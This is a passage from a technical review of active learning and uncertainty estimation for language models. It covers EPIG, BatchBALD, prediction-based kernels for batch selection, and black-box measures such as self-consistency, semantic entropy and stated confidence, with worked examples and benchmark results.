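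With a frozen language model, the selector could add a made-up worked example to the prompt instead of retraining. Scoring 200 candidate messages, each with three possible labels, by their effect on 100 other messages would take 60,000 model calls. At the prices quoted earlier, those calls would cost about $6 on GPT-6 Luna or $120 on GPT-6.1 Sol, before any reasoning tokens. The selector would need several times as many calls to separate the effect of the made-up example from random variation in the answers. Rubens and colleagues did not test anything like this.

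### Expected predictive information gain

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* proposes a score that measures influence without retraining. Expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, is the amount that the label $y$ of a candidate $x$ is expected to reveal about the label $y_*$ of another input $x_*$, drawn at random from the inputs that the model will have to handle:

$$\text{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[H(y_* \mid x_*) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\big[I(y; y_* \mid x, x_*)\big].$$

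The first form seems to require retraining for each possible $y$, as in the 2001 method of Roy and McCallum. The mutual information on the right can be computed from a committee's existing predictions. For $K$ members, the joint probability of the two labels is

$$p(y, y_* \mid x, x_*) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k(y \mid x)\, p_k(y_* \mid x_*),$$

and the mutual information measures how far this differs from the product of the two separate averages. Unlike the method of Rubens and colleagues, it also weights each possible label by how probable the committee finds it.

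Suppose four models vote on a message that customers are likely to send (the target) and on two candidates for labelling:

| Message | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| Candidate P | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmless |
| Candidate Q | harmful | harmless | harmful | harmless |

Both candidates split the committee evenly, so vote entropy and BALD rank them equally. If a person labels P harmful, the two models that agree with the label both call the target harmful, so P's label provides one bit of information about the target. If a person labels Q harmful, the two models that agree with the label, 1 and 3, still disagree about the target, so Q's label provides no information about it. EPIG averages this information gain over many targets.

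The example uses only votes, so a selector that sees only the models' outputs can compute a version of EPIG. But four votes are far too few in practice. If four models split evenly on two unrelated messages, the splits will match or be exact opposites one time in three, and either result would look like a full bit of shared information.

The targets don't need labels, and people never have to see them. A company that can't show customers' private messages to its labellers could use those messages as targets and choose candidates from a public collection. If the company doesn't know what inputs to expect, it can draw targets from the pool. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea of using targets to a score that David MacKay introduced in 1992.

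In tests on telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, with 300 labels each, EPIG matched or beat BALD with both a neural network and a random forest. The forest is the more relevant case here. Each tree served as a committee member, and with the software's default settings, trees grow until almost every leaf contains a single class. Their "probabilities" were therefore mostly 0 or 1, much like votes. (An outsider who sees only the forest's final answer wouldn't have those votes.)

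EPIG's largest gain over BALD came in a test on handwritten digits. The task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits, so most of it was irrelevant. EPIG still performed strongly when the target inputs came from that same pool.

### Redundancy within a batch

Choosing examples by their influence scores can still fill a batch with near-copies. If labelling one terraced house would tell us a lot about its street, labelling the house next door would too, so both get high scores.

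*BatchBALD* demonstrates the problem with a dataset of handwritten digits in which every image appears three times with slight noise. When choosing batches of ten images to label, plain BALD did worse than the random baseline because it selected copies of the same image. It did even worse as the number of copies grew.

The remedy is to score the batch jointly. Plain BALD adds up what each label would reveal about the model, so it counts shared information more than once. BatchBALD computes what the labels would reveal together:

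$$I(y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta) = H(y_1,\dots,y_b) - \sum_{i=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(y_i \mid \theta)\big].$$

Comparing every possible batch would take too long, so the selector builds one greedily. It starts with the highest-scoring example, then repeatedly adds the one that raises the joint score most. The amount an example would add never increases as the batch grows, and for scores with this property, a greedy batch always reaches at least 63% of the best possible score.

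On ordinary handwritten digits, labelled in batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy, compared with 250 for BALD. On CINIC-10, a harder set of photographs, BatchBALD reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, while BALD needed 1,330. BatchBALD beat random choice on a dataset with 47 classes of letters and digits, where BALD did not.

The joint entropy is hard to compute because the number of possible label combinations grows exponentially with the size of the batch. Ten messages with three possible labels each have 59,049 combinations, and a hundred have about $5 \times 10^{47}$. The experiments used exact calculation for roughly the first four examples of a batch and random sampling after that. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) gives an approximation for large batches that takes less computation.

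BatchBALD has another limit if the members return only votes, because the joint score then can't exceed $\log_2 K$, which is 3.3 bits for ten members. Four well-chosen messages could be enough to give every member a different sequence of answers. After that, no remaining message can raise the score, so the rest of the batch is arbitrary.

Joint scoring also requires each committee member to stay the same from one example to the next. BatchBALD's committee was one network run several times with different random units switched off, and each run had to keep the same units off for every image to capture the links between images. A language model's repeated answers at temperature 1 can show that it is unsure about two messages, but they can't show whether the two uncertainties are connected, because the randomness in each call is independent. Members defined by fixed prompts or fixed sets of worked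 examples can show this, because each member uses the same prompt or examples for every message.

### The predictive covariance kernel

In regression, the joint score is much easier to compute. If the predictions follow a joint Gaussian distribution, everything depends on how they vary together across the committee, and no list of possible labels is needed. Kirsch builds his black-box method on this. He defines the *predictive covariance kernel* as the covariance between the predictions for two inputs over all the models that remain plausible:

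$$k_{\text{pred}}(x_i, x_j) = \operatorname{Cov}_{\omega}\big[\mu(x_i;\omega),\, \mu(x_j;\omega)\big],$$

where $\mu(x;\omega)$ is the prediction of model $\omega$ for input $x$. (A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two inputs.) With $K$ trained models, the estimate is

$$\hat{k}_{\text{pred}}(x_i, x_j) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar\mu_k(x_i)\,\bar\mu_k(x_j),$$

where $\bar\mu_k(x)$ is member $k$'s prediction minus the committee's average for that input. The whole calculation uses only predicted numbers. Each input gets a list of $K$ numbers, which does the job that an embedding from inside the network does in other methods.

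Suppose four models predict the prices of two flats in the same block, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a farmhouse, $x_3$. In units of £10,000, their predictions differ from the committee's averages by:

| Home | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (flat) | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| $x_2$ (flat) | 1.8 | −1.8 | 1.8 | −1.8 | 3.24 |
| $x_3$ (farmhouse) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

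Ranking by variance selects both flats. But the models that predict above the models' average for one flat also do so for the other, so the covariance between the two flats' predictions is 3.6. The covariance between the predictions for $x_1$ and the farmhouse is $(2 - 2 - 2 + 2)/4 = 0$.

To score a pair, the selector adds the variance of the noise in sale prices, here 1, to each home's own variance and takes the determinant of the resulting matrix. For the two flats and for the flat with the farmhouse, that gives

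$$\det\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3.6 \\ 3.6 & 4.24 \end{pmatrix} = 8.24, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = 10.$$

The joint score therefore selects $x_1$ and $x_3$. The information in bits is half the base-2 logarithm of the determinant. The two flats give 1.52 bits, and the flat and the farmhouse give 1.66 bits.

The greedy procedure reaches the same answer one home at a time. After it picks $x_1$, the remaining variance of $x_2$ is $3.24 - 3.6^2/5 = 0.648$, while that of the farmhouse is still 1. The selector can calculate this before anyone looks up the price of $x_1$, because the remaining variance in this kind of Gaussian model doesn't depend on the label's value, as *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) explains for EPIG. The selector can therefore choose a whole batch without retraining, and people can label it in parallel.

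The flats also show how redundancy relates to influence. Their separate scores of 1.16 and 1.04 bits add up to 0.68 bits more than their joint score. This difference is the information that one flat's price would give about the other's. It is redundant if both flats are in the batch, but if people label only one, it is the benefit to the unlabelled flat, which is what EPIG measures.

#### Why gradients approximate the same quantity

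Many methods with internal access compare examples by their gradients, and Kirsch shows that this is an approximation to comparing their predictions. Let $\bar\omega$ be the average weights of the plausible models and $g(x)$ the gradient of the prediction at those weights. For weights $\omega$ close to the average,

$$\mu(x;\omega) \approx \mu(x;\bar\omega) + g(x)^\top(\omega - \bar\omega),$$

and so

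$$k_{\text{pred}}(x_i, x_j) \approx g(x_i)^\top \operatorname{Cov}[\omega]\, g(x_j).$$

The covariance of the weights is unknown, so gradient methods estimate it from the curvature of the training loss around one trained network. They therefore make two approximations, both of which assume that the plausible models lie close together. With few labels, networks trained from different starting weights may reach quite different solutions. The predictions of ten networks reflect those differences directly, whereas the gradients of one network describe only small changes around its solution.

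For forests and other models without gradients, Kirsch assumes that the only unknown is which committee member is best, and the same kernel follows exactly from this assumption.

### Running BADGE, BAIT and LCMD on predictions

*A Framework and Benchmark for Deep Batch Active Learning for Regression* (Holzmüller, Zaverkin and colleagues, 2022) separates the kernel, which measures similarity between examples, from the rule that picks a batch. Any rule in the framework can be used with any kernel. Kirsch kept the rules and replaced the kernels based on gradients and embeddings with one based on predictions.

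Some of the rules need a distance, which a kernel provides as

$$d^2(x_i, x_j) = k(x_i,x_i) + k(x_j,x_j) - 2k(x_i,x_j).$$

The squared distance is $4 + 3.24 - 7.2 = 0.04$ between the two flats and 5 between $x_1$ and the farmhouse. BADGE weights its random draws by these squared distances, so if it starts with $x_1$, it will add the farmhouse with probability $5/5.04$, or about 99%.

BAIT looks for the batch that leaves the least total variance across the training set and the pool. *Unifying Approaches in Active Learning and Active Sampling via Fisher Information* (2022) connects it to EPIG, since both score a label by its effect on other predictions. On the three homes, BAIT would select both flats, which leaves a total variance of 1.88, compared with 1.95 for $x_1$ and the farmhouse, because a second noisy price from the block still improves the predictions for two homes. If the noise variance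 were 0.1 instead of 1, one price from the block would be enough for both flats, and BAIT would select $x_1$ and the farmhouse, which leaves 0.27, compared with 1.10 for both flats.

Holzmüller and colleagues introduced LCMD ("largest cluster maximum distance"), which divides the pool into clusters by assigning every unlabelled example to the nearest example that is already labelled or in the batch. It then finds the cluster with the largest sum of squared distances to its centre and picks the example farthest from that centre. Suppose a castle is alone in its cluster at a squared distance of 30, while another cluster has 40 terraced houses, each at a squared distance of 1. Core-set selection, which always takes the farthest example, would choose the castle, but LCMD would choose a terraced house because the houses' total of 40 is more than the castle's 30.

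This preference for crowded regions is still useful in recent work. *Force-Aware Neural Tangent Kernels for Scalable and Robust Active Learning of MLIPs* (2026), on models of the forces between atoms, describes how ranking by variance tends to select isolated points. It therefore uses variance only to make a shortlist, then picks the batch with LCMD, in this case on a gradient kernel.

### Tests on fifteen regression datasets

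Kirsch used Holzmüller and colleagues' benchmark of 15 large tables of data, with tasks such as predicting the price of a diamond or the position of a CT slice in the body. Each run started with 256 labelled examples and added 16 batches of 256, chosen from pools of about 31,000 to 199,000 examples. He trained a committee of ten neural networks, repeated each experiment at least five times, and measured each network's error separately so that the method couldn't benefit from averaging the ten predictions.

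The table shows the root mean squared test error relative to the random baseline, averaged over datasets and rounds. The percentages are calculated from the average logarithmic errors that Kirsch reports.

| Rule | How it builds a batch | Ten networks' predictions | One network's gradients or embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD | Highest individual variances | 1% higher | 13% higher |
| BatchBALD | Highest joint score | 6% lower | 6% lower |
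| BAIT | Least total variance left | 8% lower | 13% lower |
| ACS-FW | Weighted batch that imitates the pool | 26% higher | 3% lower |
| Core-set selection | Farthest from everything chosen | 17% lower | 9% lower |
| BADGE | Random, weighted by squared distance | 16% lower | 12% lower |
| LCMD | Farthest point of the largest cluster | 19% lower | 17% lower |

Selecting from predictions alone worked as well as or better than selecting with access to the network's internals for every rule except BAIT and ACS-FW. The choice of rule mattered more than the type of access. BALD with full access to the network did worse than random choice, while LCMD on predictions alone had the lowest error in the table. These differences in error do not measure how many labels each method would save.

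The comparison favours predictions because, for most rules, the internal version used the network's last layer, which is not the best kernel available. When Kirsch repeated the test with the strongest gradient kernels that Holzmüller and colleagues had found, predictions were ahead for four of the seven rules, and BADGE's lead shrank to about 1%. Each prediction-based run also used ten networks, while each gradient-based run used one. Kirsch attributes the advantage to the ensemble, so the results do not show that outputs contain more information than gradients. A selector with internal access to ten networks could use both their outputs and their gradients.

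BAIT probably did poorly because the committee is small. The committee's ten centred predictions add up to zero, so they can vary in only nine independent directions. With the tiny noise variance in this benchmark, nine well-chosen examples can remove almost all the variance that the kernel registers, and BAIT then has little basis for choosing the other 247 in the batch. Holzmüller and colleagues warn that rules of this kind may need at least as many features as there are training examples. Distance-based rules don't depend on remaining variance in this way.

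Results from a random forest of 100 trees fit this explanation. With each tree as a committee member, BAIT had the lowest error of all the rules, 17% below that of random choice. Every rule except BALD beat random choice, although ACS-FW did so by only 1%.

That test assumes that the selector can read each tree's prediction, which isn't possible with access only to a forest's outputs. The selector would instead have to train several forests and compare their final answers. Kirsch tried this with ten forests, each trained on resampled data. Most of the rules gave little or no improvement over random choice, probably because each forest averages 100 trees, so forests disagree much less than trees do. LCMD and BADGE still had errors about 15% lower than random choice. (Kirsch names only these two as better than random in his text, but core-set selection is also ahead in his table, by 9%.)

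Gradient-boosted trees gave weaker results again. The committee consisted of up to 20 partial versions of a single boosted model, so its members shared most of their trees. BADGE and LCMD reduced the error by 7% to 8%, core-set selection reduced it by 4%, and the other four rules did worse than random choice. Enlarging this kind of committee from 5 to 160 members didn't help. More members generally helped with neural networks and ordinary forests, but LCMD improved at first and then got worse. A developer should therefore check how much the members differ before adding more.

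Larger batches generally reduced the performance of every selection rule. With neural networks, rules that used predictions outperformed rules that used the model's internals until the batch size reached 4,096, the total of all sixteen standard batches. At that size, the selector relies on models that have seen few labels, and gradients worked as well as predictions.

The method's main drawback is repeated training. Choosing 16 batches with ten networks takes 160 training runs, compared with 16 for a gradient method. For this reason, Holzmüller and colleagues' benchmark leaves out methods that train several networks. When the networks are trained on tables of numbers, the extra runs cost little compared with expert labels. A closed language model would need ten fine-tuning jobs per batch.

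Kirsch tested only regression. Classification would need further approximations, because class labels don't follow a Gaussian distribution and their noise varies from example to example. A developer could code votes as 0 and 1 and apply the same covariance formula, but the determinant would no longer measure information exactly, and Kirsch's experiments don't show how well the resulting batches would work.

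Some language-model tasks are closer to what he tested. If a frozen model marks essays out of 100, ten prompts with different sets of marked essays could form the committee, and the marks it gives with each prompt would be enough to compute the kernel. The developer could then add each newly marked essay to the examples in some of the prompts instead of retraining. As with any committee made from prompts, they would have to test it against the random baseline.

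## Uncertainty read from a language model's text

A selector can compare marks out of 100 by subtraction, but most language models answer in words, so a selector that sees only their outputs first has to decide whether two answers differ. It can then measure how much the answers vary when it repeats or rewords the question, or use the confidence stated in the model's output. In June 2026, Wang and Zhang tested 24 of these measures, which they review in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*.

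### Agreement among repeated samples

The simplest measure is self-consistency. The selector sends the same input to the model $K$ times, takes the most common answer as the model's answer, and uses that answer's share of the $K$ responses as the confidence. Recent benchmarks usually set $K$ to five. If four of the five answers are "complaint", the confidence is 0.8.

The same five answers can give several other scores. The distinct-answer rate rescales the number of different answers, $d$, to run from 0 to 1:

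$$\text{distinct-answer rate} = \frac{d - 1}{K - 1}.$$

Entropy uses the share of every answer, and a fourth measure uses only the gap between the two largest shares. Five answers can split in just seven ways:

| Split of five answers | Distinct-answer rate | 1 − largest share | 1 − gap between top two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.72 |
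| 3, 2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.37 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.52 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 2.32 |

The distinct-answer rate is 0.5 for both a 3–1–1 split and a 2–2–1 split, although only the first has a clear favourite. Entropy does distinguish them, at 1.37 and 1.52 bits. The measures can also rank splits in opposite orders. A 3–1–1 split has higher entropy than a 3–2 split because it has more distinct answers, but the 3–2 split is more uncertain by the gap between the top two answers because its runner-up is closer.

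With two possible labels, only the first three rows can occur, and the distinct-answer rate is always 0 or 0.25. If 2,000 messages in a pool of 10,000 produce a split, they all tie for the highest rate, and a developer who can afford 500 labels might as well draw from them at random. Entropy separates 4–1 splits from 3–2 splits, but it still has only three possible values for the whole pool.

Estimating entropy from five answers also makes a model look more certain than it is. A model that gives its preferred label 90% of the time will give that label in all five answers 59% of the time, and its estimated entropy will then be zero. If a model chooses between two labels with equal probability, its true entropy is 1 bit, but the average estimate from five answers is 0.83 bits.

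Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, compared these scores on a task with a small, fixed set of labels. Fourteen language models graded students' answers to 14 questions, on scales of 0 to 3 or 0 to 4, and each model graded every answer five times. The researchers ranked 14 uncertainty measures by how well they separated wrong grades from right ones. Entropy had the best average rank, 4.71, followed by the largest share at 4.82. The gap averaged 5.20 and the number of distinct grades 5.86. The best measure varied more between questions than between models, so these averages are only a rough guide for a new task.

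### Grouping answers by meaning

Free-text answers rarely match word for word. Suppose a developer asks a model what a customer's main problem is, and gets "The parcel came late", "Delivery was late", "The order arrived late", "The box was damaged" and "She wants a refund". Counting exact strings gives five different answers and the maximum entropy of 2.32 bits, although the first three mean the same thing.

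Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning before it counts them. In its original form it weights each group by the model's token probabilities, which requires score access. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, describe the version that remains when those are hidden, *discrete semantic entropy*:

1. Ask the model the same question $K$ times.
2. Compare every pair of answers with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small classifier that judges whether one text implies another. Put two answers in the same group only if each implies the other.
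3. Divide the size of each group by $K$ to get its share, $p_g$.
4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, $-\sum_g p_g \log_2 p_g$.

The five answers about the customer form groups of 3, 1 and 1, so their entropy is 1.37 bits. Calculating it takes five calls to the opaque model and 20 comparisons by the NLI model, two for each of the ten pairs, but the developer can run the NLI model on an ordinary computer. Zhao and colleagues put the original question before each answer when comparing them, which helps with short answers such as "Tuesday" that imply very little alone.

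Grouping outputs by meaning is unnecessary when the task has fixed labels, and it can make the score worse. Li and colleagues also applied discrete semantic entropy to the reasons models wrote for their grades, and it had the worst average rank of all 14 measures at separating right from wrong grades. This is probably because a model can justify the same grade in several ways, and each justification may end up in its own group.

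### Graphs of similar answers

Grouping requires a yes-or-no decision about every pair of answers. If one of the answers had been "The parcel came three days late", it would imply "The parcel came late" but not the reverse, so strict grouping would separate them. The split would become 2–1–1–1 and the entropy would rise from 1.37 to 1.92 bits, although the separated answers agree about the problem.

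Graph measures avoid this by treating each answer as a point and giving each pair a similarity $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, such as the average of the two implication probabilities. The *degree* measure is one minus the average similarity:

$$U_{\text{degree}} = 1 - \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{ij}.$$

For clean groups of 3, 1 and 1, the similarities add up to $9 + 1 + 1 = 11$, and the score is $1 - 11/25 = 0.56$. Groups of 2, 2 and 1 score 0.64. If the "three days late" answer in the group of 3 has a similarity of only 0.5 to each of the other two late-delivery answers, the score rises from 0.56 to 0.64. Putting that answer in its own group would give 0.72.

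Another measure sums $\max(0, 1-\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph. The sum is a soft count of groups. With clean groups it equals the number of groups, so it gives 3 to both 3–1–1 and 2–2–1 and has the same ties as the distinct-answer rate. It adds detail to that rate only when some answers are partially similar. Zhao and colleagues prove that semantic entropy is a special case of their method, SeSE, which also looks for groups within groups.

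For long answers, SelfCheckGPT scores one sentence at a time. The selector generates a main answer and several samples, then scores each sentence in the main answer by averaging the probability that each sample contradicts it. With five samples, this takes six model calls, and a reviewer can check the highest-scoring sentence first.

All the graph measures can use the same five answers, so trying a different one costs no further model calls.

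### Why repeated samples cannot separate ambiguity from ignorance

A selector that repeats one prompt to one model learns how varied the answers are, but not why they vary. The argument has four steps:

1. As long as the weights and the prompt stay the same, each call draws an answer from the same distribution, independently of the other calls.
2. More calls therefore only give a better estimate of that distribution. The entropy of the answer shares approaches its predictive entropy.
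3. An ambiguous example and an unfamiliar one can have the same distribution of answers.
4. Any score calculated from the answers will then behave in the same way for both examples, however many samples the selector collects.

The first premise can fail if a provider changes the model between calls, but that would only add noise. The second is ordinary statistics. The third clearly holds for labels, since messages A and B in the earlier committee example both had an average probability of 0.5. It is less certain for full text. A model might write that one message's label depends on whether insults count as harmful, and give confused reasons for another. A score based on those reasons could in principle distinguish the two messages, but counting labels discards the reasons.

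Researchers describe these measures inconsistently. Wang and Zhang write that repeated sampling mainly captures ambiguity, while Zhao and colleagues describe it as an estimate of total uncertainty, which includes both ambiguity and ignorance. The second description fits the argument better, because a model that can't identify the winner of a minor prize may well give five different names even though the question isn't ambiguous.

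Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, show that disagreement among a model's answers can be a badly misleading measure of uncertainty. They wrote 12,000 questions with exactly one, two, four or six correct answers, such as naming one person who received a certain award between two dates. Widening the dates adds correct answers without changing the kind of knowledge required. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B rose from 48.0% to 61.7%, but the average agreement among its answers fell from 51.3% to 35.9%. A selector that ranks by disagreement would therefore prioritise questions with more correct answers, even though the model is more accurate on them.

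Confidence fell by 15.4 percentage points in the Llama model with 70 billion parameters and by 5.6 points in the one with 8 billion. Wang and colleagues think it fell more in the larger model because larger models have learned more of the valid answers and so alternate between them. Their remedy adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers, which requires access to the model's scores. A developer could instead rewrite the question so that only one answer is correct, for example by asking for the earliest winner.

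### Changing the prompt, adding an answer or asking another model

The argument above assumes a fixed prompt and a fixed model, so the obvious way round it is to change one of them.

SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", rewords the input. If $x_0$ is the original question, $x_i$ a reworded version, and $y_0$ and $y_i$ the answers to them, its confidence in the original answer is

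$$C = \frac{\sum_i s(y_0, y_i)\, s(x_0, x_i)}{\sum_i s(x_0, x_i)},$$

where $s$ measures similarity. Rewordings that stay closer to the original count for more. Wang and Zhang used four rewordings and the original, so each example took five model calls plus at least one to write the rewordings.

However, one answer per wording isn't enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. If the five answers split 3–2, the split could come from the changes in wording or from randomness that would appear even if the wording stayed the same. The selector has to sample each wording several times. Suppose it collects five answers for each of five wordings, and 15 of the 25 answers are "harmful", giving an overall entropy of 0.97 bits. If every wording splits 3–2, the average entropy within a wording is also 0.97 bits, and the disagreement between wordings is zero. If three wordings always give "harmful"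 and two always give "harmless", the entropy within each wording is zero and the disagreement is 0.97 bits.

This takes 25 model calls, excluding those that write the rewordings, and the estimate is still biased. If every wording had a true probability of 0.5, five answers would underestimate the entropy within each wording more than 25 answers would underestimate the total entropy, so the estimate would be about 0.14 bits of disagreement when there was none. Even real disagreement may reflect only sensitivity to phrasing, as with any committee made from prompts.

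The selector can instead include an earlier answer in the next prompt, for example by telling the model that another reader called the message harmful. Probability theory supports this test. For message A, where all three committee members gave 0.5, learning one answer shouldn't change the prediction for a second. For message B, where they gave 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, an answer of "harmful" makes the first member more likely to be right and should raise the probability of another "harmful" from 0.50 to 0.71. The two answers then share 0.14 bits of information, less than the members' full disagreement of 0.35 bits, because one answer only partly reveals which member is right. Taking five samples without the added answer and five with it would require ten calls.

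A language model may go along with whatever it is told, in which case A would move as well. There is some evidence of this. In a method called Collab, five copies of a model with different roles propose answers and five general-purpose copies then reconsider them, for at least ten calls in total. Wang and Zhang suspect that popular wrong answers swayed the other copies. Wang and colleagues tried a related check in which the model saw several candidate answers before judging whether one was true. Its confidence stayed between 87% and 88% however many correct answers a question had, so multiple correct answers no longer caused false alarms. But accuracy was only between 48% and 62%, so the model was heavily overconfident.

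Comparing a model's answer with a second model's takes only one extra call. Wang and Zhang report that Xue and colleagues found that even a weaker second model adds useful information, and argue that checking agreement among one model's own samples may already reveal nearly as much as it can. But a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong or whether the example is ambiguous.

### Stated confidence

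A selector can also ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This takes one call and doesn't require comparing texts. One version, TopK, asks for several candidate answers with a probability for each. Another, *verbalized probability distribution* (VPD), requires the probabilities to add up to 1 and, for open questions, includes a "none of the above" option. For example, a model classifying a message might give 0.62 for complaint, 0.25 for order, 0.08 for question and 0.05 for none of these.

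The selector can calculate a margin of 0.37 or an entropy from these numbers, as it could with score access, but the model writes them in the same way as any other text, and they may differ greatly from the probabilities it actually gives its tokens. On the questions with one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B stated an average confidence of 94.8% and was right 48.0% of the time. When it was asked for several candidates, its average confidence fell to 81.9% on these questions and to 56.9% on questions with six correct answers, perhaps because it divided its probability among several valid ones.

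In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 115 phrases that express confidence, such as "probably", and the probabilities that people attach to them, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". They used these values to score answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. The scores distinguished wrong answers from right ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on school maths problems, they did worse than chance, so a selector that used them to pick out likely errors would tend to send people correct answers.

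Duan and colleagues therefore propose learning a value for each phrase from answers already marked right or wrong. The values then reflect how the model uses the phrases, but learning them uses up labels before selection begins.

Learned values may also fail to carry over to another task. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They defined a phrase's confidence as the average share of resampled answers that did not contradict the sentences containing it. When they used the value from one part of a dataset to predict confidence in another part, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. Across datasets, the average error was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

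Most models ranked the hedging phrases in a similar order from task to task, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation across tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. It is probably safest to use the phrases only for a two-level score, hedged or not hedged, which brings back the problem of ties.

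### Hybrid measures

Hybrid measures combine agreement with stated confidence. BSDetector asks the model to judge its own answer as correct, incorrect or not sure, and scores these as 1, 0 and 0.5. Its confidence is

$$C = 0.7 \times \text{agreement with the samples} + 0.3 \times \text{self-judgement}.$$

When three of five samples agree with the answer, the confidence is 0.72 if the model judges the answer correct, 0.57 if it isn't sure and 0.42 if it judges it incorrect. With two labels and the majority answer, the confidence can take nine values, compared with three for agreement alone, so there are fewer ties. Scoring a separate main answer takes seven model calls: one for the answer, five for the samples and one for the judgement.

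A model may express high confidence in several answers that can't all be true, and DiNCo corrects for this. If the model gives 0.8 to one answer and 0.7 to an incompatible one, DiNCo divides 0.8 by the total of 1.5 to get 0.53. It then averages this with the agreement among samples. Wang and Zhang collected the competing answers in one call, for a total of six calls per example.

SteerConf asks the model the same question several times, with prompts that call for different levels of caution. Suppose five prompts, from very cautious to very confident, produce stated confidences of 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95, and four of the five answers match. SteerConf multiplies the average confidence (0.75) by a measure of how stable the confidences are (0.81) and by the share of matching answers (0.8), which gives 0.49. Multiplying three numbers below 1 tends to give a low score, which is harmless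 for ranking but can make the model look much less reliable than it is.

### AUROC, calibration and the June 2026 benchmark

The benchmark scores these measures in two ways. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged.

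Calibration concerns the numbers themselves. If a model is right on 70 of the 100 answers to which it gives 90% confidence, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The *expected calibration error* divides the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. A selector that always labels the top 500 examples needs only the ranking. Calibration matters if its rule is to label everything below 70% confidence, or if the pool mixes tasks on which the model's confidence means different things.

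Wang and Zhang tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini on four datasets. TriviaQA (general knowledge), HotpotQA (questions that need several steps) and CoQA (conversations) had open-ended questions, while TruthfulQA was multiple choice. They used 500 questions from each dataset and five samples per question.

The table gives the range of average scores within each family. The call counts follow from the set-up, with five prompts for SteerConf.

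| Measures | Model calls per question | AUROC, open questions | Calibration error, open questions (points) | AUROC, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, asked once | 1 | 0.70–0.77 | 14–25 | 0.75–0.80 |
| Stated confidence, averaged over five answers | 5 | 0.79–0.83 | 9–15 | 0.78–0.85 |
| Repeated samples: semantic entropy, graphs and similar | 5–6 | 0.76–0.78 | 13–21 | 0.69 (semantic entropy only) |
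| Rephrased inputs | 5, plus rewording | 0.76–0.78 | 12–14 | Not tested |
| Comparison of reasoning or explanations | 5–6 for open questions | 0.70–0.76 | 19–28 | 0.50–0.86 |
| Several agents | 10 or more for Collab | 0.72–0.79 | 16–20 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Hybrids | 5–7 for open questions | 0.78–0.83 | 13–17 | 0.77–0.86 |

With the same five calls to the model, asking for a confidence each time worked better than only comparing the answers. On open questions, the best repeated-sampling measure, SelfCheckGPT, scored 0.783, while averaged VPD scored 0.825 and SteerConf 0.826. Part of this gap could arise because the methods sometimes chose different answers and so had different errors to find. But their accuracy was similar, at 69.6% for the sampling measures and 70.5% for averaged VPD.

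The choice of formula mattered little among the repeated-sampling methods. Semantic entropy came last at 0.761, and the degree measure reached 0.782. Measures based on implication generally did better than those based on the overall similarity of two texts. Wang and Zhang attribute this to answers that look alike but conflict on a date or a name. A developer who has collected five answers would probably gain more from also asking the model for its confidence than from using a more elaborate graph.

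The case for stated confidence is strongest for GPT-5-mini, the only closed model in the test. On all three open datasets, one call with VPD gave a higher AUROC than any of the 11 sampling measures, including those that rephrase the input. Repeating VPD five times helped on two datasets but lowered its AUROC on CoQA from 0.80 to 0.73. GPT-5-mini got about 94% of the CoQA questions right, so the drop depends on fewer than 30 wrong answers and could easily be noise. None of the four models tested is among the strongest available in late 2026, so the comparison is worth repeating on a current one.

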